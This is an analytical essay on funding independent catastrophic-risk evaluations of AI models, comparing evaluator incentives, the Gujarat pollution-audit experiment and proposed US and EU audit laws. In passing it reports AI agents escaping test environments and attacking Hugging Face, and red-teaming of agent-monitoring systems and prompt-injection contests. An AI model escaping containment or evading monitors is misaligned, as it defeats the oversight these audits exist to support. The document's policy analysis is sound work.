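METR doesn't accept money from AI developers, but other evaluators do. A developer that wants to measure a dangerous ability can hire a specialist or use its own staff, who can test the model without its safeguards and don't need an access agreement. Developers rarely publish separate budgets for either option.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its work in their reports on new models, and it has also worked with the British government. Irregular announced $80 million of investment in September 2025. Gray Swan, a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University, pays large numbers of people to attack AI systems. A competition it ran in 2025, whose sponsors included AISI and several developers, drew about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents for about $170,000 in prizes. Many of the attacks were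 prompt injections, so the results were useful to deployers too, and Gray Swan also sells security products to ordinary companies. Scale AI is much larger and mainly supplies developers with training data, but it also has a testing business. In 2024 it helped create a public set of questions that indirectly measure a model's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

For the dangerous-capability work, then, the known customers are mostly developers, with governments second. A company with so few possible buyers is in an awkward position. Imagine an evaluator with three customers that each pay $3 million a year, and with costs of $8 million. It makes a profit of $1 million, but if one customer leaves, it loses $2 million. Now suppose that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing a customer by 20 percentage points. The report would cost the evaluator

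0.2 × $3 million = $600,000

on average, more than half its profit. A firm that sold $50,000 injection tests to 180 banks would have the same revenue, and the same increase in the risk of losing one bank would cost it $10,000.

An evaluator can protect itself without falsifying anything by agreeing to a narrower question, describing a result more gently, or letting the developer decide what to publish. A developer can also offer jobs to the evaluator's testers or buy the evaluator.

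Scale AI's experience shows how quickly a few customers can leave. After Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly moved work elsewhere because they were worried about a rival's stake in the company. A small evaluator would be affected in the same way if its customers left over a harsh report.

It is less clear how having so few buyers affects prices. A handful of buyers can usually push prices down, but very few people can do the work, and a developer with a release date can't wait long for a cheaper offer. Venture capital investors may also let an evaluator charge less than its costs while it tries to grow.

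Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic as a client wouldn't threaten it, which makes it easier for Accenture to be candid. But it makes its money helping companies and governments deploy AI, and a frightening report could hurt that business.

METR avoids these pressures on its income by giving developers its work almost free. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and, according to METR, found several novel vulnerabilities. Three weeks at METR's highest advertised salary comes to about $29,000, less than the cost of the bank's injection test. Anthropic could easily have paid that, but METR refuses such payments, so the fact that donors funded the work is poor evidence that developers are unwilling to spend.

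### Are there only three kinds of payer?

Developers, governments and philanthropists make nearly all the known purchases. Investors also finance Irregular and Goodfire, and Accenture says it will invest in Faculty's work. These investors expect to recover their money from customers, who will be the same three groups unless deployers start buying too.

Insurers are a small exception. The insurer AIUC was among the funders AVERI named in January, but it was paying for research on audits that it might use in its own business, not for a test of a particular model.

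Some deployers help fund catastrophic-risk testing indirectly, through products they buy for themselves. A company that buys Watcher provides income to Apollo, which also tests unreleased models for deception. If Watcher became very profitable, ordinary companies that buy it for their coding agents could help pay for catastrophic-risk research.

Deployers probably contribute most through the price they pay for the model. The bank in the example pays its developer $2 million a year. If the developer spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on testing for catastrophic risks, $2,000 of that comes from the bank, ten times what the weapons test was worth to it. The bank contributes because the cost is included in the price of a model it wants anyway. It would have little reason to object if the developer stopped testing and cut its price by 0.1 per cent.

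Deployers already help pay for the tests, but they don't choose them or see all the results. The claim that only three kinds of payer exist is therefore wrong about who funds the tests, though roughly right about who orders them.

### How the sums compare

The table mixes annual budgets, one-off gifts and promises, so the rows shouldn't be added up as they stand.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | What it pays for |
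|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | $13.6 million in 2024; about $71 million committed in six months to August 2026 | Tests of autonomous abilities, loss of control and monitoring |
| Donors | AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Standards for audits |
| British government | AISI | About £66 million a year | Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control; research |
| US Congress | CAISI's forerunner | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Tests of national-security risks; standards |
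| European Commission | Outside contractors | Up to €9.08 million over three years | Methods and tools for testing |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Their evaluation work | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards |
| Investors | Irregular | $80 million in 2025 | Growth of a firm that tests hacking abilities |
| Developers | Own staff and contractors | Seldom published | All kinds of catastrophic-risk test |

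The donors and governments in the table provide about $130 million a year, if METR's commitments are spread over three years and AVERI's over two, and the British budget is converted at $1.33 to the pound. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, since AISI's budget covers much besides testing and the table leaves out SecureBio, Transluce and many smaller grants. If the Anthropic and Accenture plan means $1 billion between them, spent evenly, it would add $200 million a year, more than all the donors and governments provide. That figure is the least certain because it is only an expectation.

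Spending on enterprise AI security is even harder to estimate, because suppliers bundle tests with filters and monitors. If 2,600 companies each bought one injection test a year at the running example's price, they would spend $130 million. Far more than 2,600 large companies use AI, so the real figure is probably higher. The prices of security start-ups also suggest a large market. F5, a network-security company, agreed in 2025 to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which sells attack tests and filters for AI products. That price reflects hopes of future profit, so it is weak evidence of what customers spend now, but nobody expects comparable profits from testing models for pathogens.

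Spending on AI development is far larger. Anthropic's reported computing commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade average about $52 billion a year, or 400 times the $130 million that donors and governments spend examining several developers. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion averages about $183 million a day, more than the whole $130 million.

A ratio of 400 to 1 doesn't prove that testing is underfunded, since finding a fault can cost far less than building the thing that contains it. It's better to compare the cost of more tests with the harm they would prevent. The forecasters' figures given earlier imply that repeating the laboratory trial could be worth about twice as much to society as it costs. METR's difficulty in hiring suggests that another $100 million wouldn't buy many such trials next year, though the money might lead more people to train for the work.

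## How other industries pay for inspection, and what is proposed for AI

Factories can also harm people who never buy anything from them, and governments have long made factories pay for inspection. In 1996, a court order created a market for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The audit reports were so unreliable that the state's regulator hardly used them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

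The order requires factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false readings could lose its certificate.

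In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. A random draw left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

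1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

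Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories still under the old rules. They found 59 per cent of these factories above the legal limit for dust and soot, whereas auditors had reported 7 per cent.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
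| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.)

The new rules made auditors much more honest, though the last two rows suggest that some still invented convenient numbers. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

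The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories, and nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The change in air pollution and the 2.7-point rise in the share of readings within the limit were both small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also inflated the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

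The worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

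### What the experiment can and can't credit

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the factories in the scheme rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests the bonus helped. But every factory in the scheme got the bonus at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker than the main one.

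Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat experiment depended on each other. A factory that could still choose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if pay were flat, and auditors whose work wasn't checked could accept higher pay and go on inventing readings. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding works on its own.

The researchers also paid for the central fund with money they had raised for the study. The experiment shows what can happen when a factory stops paying its own auditor, but it doesn't show that factories would pay into such a fund. The new rules also didn't lead more factories to take part. Between 26 and 36 per cent of the factories in each group filed no report in a given year, although some had closed or disputed that the law applied to them.

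Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive".

An AI version of the colleges' checks would have a second team repeat part of an evaluator's work. Repeating a fifth of the $500,000 weapons test would add roughly $100,000. Finding the team would be harder than paying for it, because very few people can judge whether a model helps to make a pathogen, whereas any competent chemist can measure dust. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI seem the obvious candidates, since they have some of the skills and don't depend on developers for their income. They would still need a right of access, which neither has under its voluntary arrangement with OpenAI.

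### Why boiler owners paid for inspection

Some owners of dangerous equipment have bought inspections without a court order. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test products such as cars and medical devices.

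The owners had a good reason to pay. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and an explosion could wreck the owner's building, kill his workers and stop his production. Suppose a boiler has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying a $2 million factory, and an annual inspection halves that chance. The inspection saves the owner

0.0005 × $2 million = $1,000 a year

on average. If it costs less than that, he buys it for his own sake, and his neighbours are safer for nothing.

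A boiler owner can also find out whether the inspectors are any good. An association with 1,000 such boilers would expect 20 explosions in 20 years without inspections and 10 with them. Members could compare their record with that of owners outside the association.

The AI disaster in the running example is too rare for anyone to judge testers by their track record, and most of the harm would fall on third parties.

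Koivula and Tlaie draw the lesson that AI companies should create trusted inspection bodies before the first disaster. That would be sensible, but the boiler owners acted only after an explosion, when they had reason to fear more.

AI agents that escape their test environments are more like boilers, because they have caused several embarrassing accidents and could easily cause more. OpenAI let outside assessors in to study loss of control four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Weapons risks have produced no similar series of accidents, so a voluntary scheme modeled on the one for boilers would probably neglect them.

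### Six ways to pay for AI inspection

The main proposals for AI differ on whether inspection should be mandatory, but most would let the developer hire the inspector.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Law; audits compulsory from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer | In use; signing is voluntary |
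| California's SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment | The same company | Law; nobody has to buy |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list if it is very large | In committee in September 2026 |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | The fund | Proposal |
| Audits that customers reward | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Proposal |

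Only the common fund takes the choice of tester away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did with factories.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Europe

Illinois is the first US state to make AI developers buy outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration opposed state laws on AI developers.

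Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

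- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

So the law covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. However, it requires an audit of the developer's conduct, which needn't include a new test of the model. Each developer writes and publishes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has kept to it. (DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the audit as covering only the part of the law about these plans, while Levi and colleagues think it covers all the developer's duties under the Act.)

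The auditor should notice if the developer's plan includes an uplift study before each major release and nobody has done one, but a developer whose plan includes only much weaker tests may be able to pass by running those. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part, so a customer such as the bank would at least learn that much.

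The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These rules bar a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but they don't stop it from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year.

A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company that considered only the fine would refuse any audit that cost more, though bad publicity would presumably hurt it more than the fine.

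NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects that AI has no recognised audit standards or certified auditors, according to the blog AnIntent. The objection has some merit, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent".

Supporters can answer that the first audits aren't due until 2028 and that auditors have little reason to develop standards before anyone has to hire them. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators also clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after hearing from Anthropic and others. That answer seems fair, but good standards wouldn't be enough by themselves. They weren't enough in Gujarat, which had certified auditors and an agreed way to measure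 dust.

The European Union comes closer to requiring an actual test. Developers can use its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that refuse to sign must show compliance another way. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code sets out when signatories need independent assessments. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the developer appoints the evaluator.

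The code makes an exception for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators are so scarce that this exception could apply often. Without it, though, the shortage could keep safe models off the market.

### Licensed verifiers

A government can also tell buyers which testers are competent. California will do this under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", including technical expertise and the handling of conflicts of interest. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

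SB 813 refers to the risks of an AI system in general and doesn't single out catastrophic ones. It says explicitly that nobody has to hire a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The framework could help a bank that wanted a weapons test but couldn't judge the people selling one, but it gives the bank little reason to want the test.

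The law does offer buyers one small reward. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the defendant can use an audit as evidence, though it won't settle the case. Suppose an audit halved the bank's 1 per cent chance of being liable for the one-in-a-million, $1 trillion disaster. That would be worth

0.000001 × 0.005 × $20 billion = $100

to the bank. Now suppose the bank also has a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million lawsuit over leaked data, and an audit would improve its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. That is worth $50,000. SB 813 may therefore do more for enterprise testing than for catastrophic-risk testing.

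Supporters could reply that a list of trustworthy verifiers is useful even if few companies volunteer at first, because developers can use it to comply with other laws. The first Illinois audits are due on the same day as California's criteria, and a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could hire one that California has approved.

The federal FRONTIER bill would make the largest developers hire such a verifier. Two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced it in July. It was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels:

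- A developer with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must hire an annual auditor to check that it follows its own safety plan.
- A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier could therefore reject a weak plan even if the developer had followed it perfectly. The verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't revise it before officials saw it.

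The bill covers nearly the same catastrophes as the Illinois law, but its definition includes something like an uplift comparison. It counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in much the same form from sources other than AI models. A developer therefore couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same help. The stricter baseline in NIST's first draft would have allowed that defense.

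King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

The main concern is competition among verifiers, because Gujarat's auditors also competed, and factories could choose the ones that gave the best results. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

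That is a serious penalty, but outcomes alone would rarely trigger it. Suppose a careless verifier approves five developers, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. After ten years, the verifier would have a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record. To revoke its licence before a disaster, officials would have to discover its carelessness by checking its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" to do this, like the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. If the proposed auditor repeated a random share of the tests, the arrangement would resemble the one that worked in Gujarat.

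### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose instead that developers stop paying their testers directly. Each leading AI company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Donors could also contribute. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set their minimum qualifications, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

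They estimate that the largest companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, and compare this with the fees that big American companies pay their financial auditors. If Anthropic's reported computing commitments of about $52 billion a year counted toward the fee, Anthropic would owe the fund $26 million. That is slightly more than METR will have each year if its donors spread their payments over three years, and would cover 13 laboratory trials at $1.9 million each.

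The proposal covers severe risks to society and threats to national security, but it leaves the choice of tests to the fund. This could be an advantage for weapons tests, because the fund wouldn't have to consider whether a test was worth buying for any single company.

The fund has no way to make companies join. A developer that stayed out would save its $26 million and still benefit if the tests prevented a rival's accident from turning the public against the whole industry. A developer could also join and then refuse its assessors the access they needed. The factories in Gujarat had neither option, because the law already required them to submit to an audit.

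Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The existing fund shows that rival developers can pay into a common pool for safety work, which partly answers the first problem. But it is much easier for developers to give money to research than to let an outsider choose their inspectors. A law could require them both to pay into the fund and to admit the inspectors it sends. The Illinois law already allows a state agency to divide its running costs among the large developers as a fee, so collecting the money shouldn't be difficult.

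### Audits that customers, investors and insurers reward

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the best case that buyers could bring about much of this without compulsion. Users, investors and insurers want to know whether a developer's safety claims are true, but the developer can't publish all the evidence without exposing trade secrets or weaknesses in its security. An auditor could read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders could trust. A developer with a good audit would find it easier to sell its models, raise money and buy insurance.

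Its authors want these audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, stolen models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company, including models that it uses only internally and that customers can't test. (Some of the many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and would gain from a larger market for audits.)

Combining the subjects in one audit helps get catastrophic risks tested, because customers have a reason to demand an audit that covers data security. Suppose a check of the developer's data security costs $500,000 and cuts each customer bank's chance of a $10 million breach by a tenth of a percentage point. The check is worth $10,000 to each bank, or $1 million to a hundred banks, which is twice its cost.

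The banks have much less reason to care about the weapons test. Even on the generous assumption that each bank's own chatbot carried the one-in-a-million risk, the hundred banks and the developer together would value the test at $420,000. That is $80,000 less than its price, so the developer would offer the data check and leave the weapons test out. Five hundred such banks would value the test enough to cover the price, but only if that assumption held.

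The AIUC-1 certificate requires quarterly testing for faults that customers notice, but it requires only guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

Defenders of customer-driven audits could reply that once the full audit became standard, customers would insist on it because an incomplete one would look suspicious. Companies often follow standards without working out the value of each part. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly for defence and health. This is probably the most promising part of the plan, because governments would bear more of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer would need only one full audit to satisfy a government, and every bank that rented the same model could then read the published conclusions.

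The paper proposes the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two as not yet feasible, and it doesn't assume that today's testers could meet the demand. It also calls for rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits.

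### What compulsion proves

An Illinois law will soon require AI developers to pay private firms to audit how they handle catastrophic risks. Because the law creates this demand, the new market does not refute the claim of market failure. If developers had already been buying as much independent scrutiny as the public needed, the law would have changed very little.

The law doesn't prove that the market failed either. Legislators can be wrong about what is worth buying, and a unanimous vote in the Illinois House shows only that the idea was popular. Proving a market failure would require evidence that the audits prevent more harm than they cost. Duflo and colleagues could at least attempt that calculation because they had measured pollution before estimating the damage it did, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI audit.

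The Gujarat results are stronger evidence of market failure than the existence of a law is. The court created high demand for audit reports, but many factories had no use for accurate information and paid too little to get it. Auditors reported more truthfully when someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. This suggests that requiring companies to buy tests won't reliably produce good ones if the companies would rather not know the results.

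Illinois and the FRONTIER bill put the duty to pay on developers, and California doesn't require anyone to pay. None of the three would make the bank commission an uplift study. They evidently treat the missing tests as a problem between developers and the public, which is close to what Calabresi's principle implies.

If the first Illinois audits in 2028 are priced well below what it costs to read a developer's records, interview its staff and check its tests, Illinois will probably have the same problem as Gujarat.
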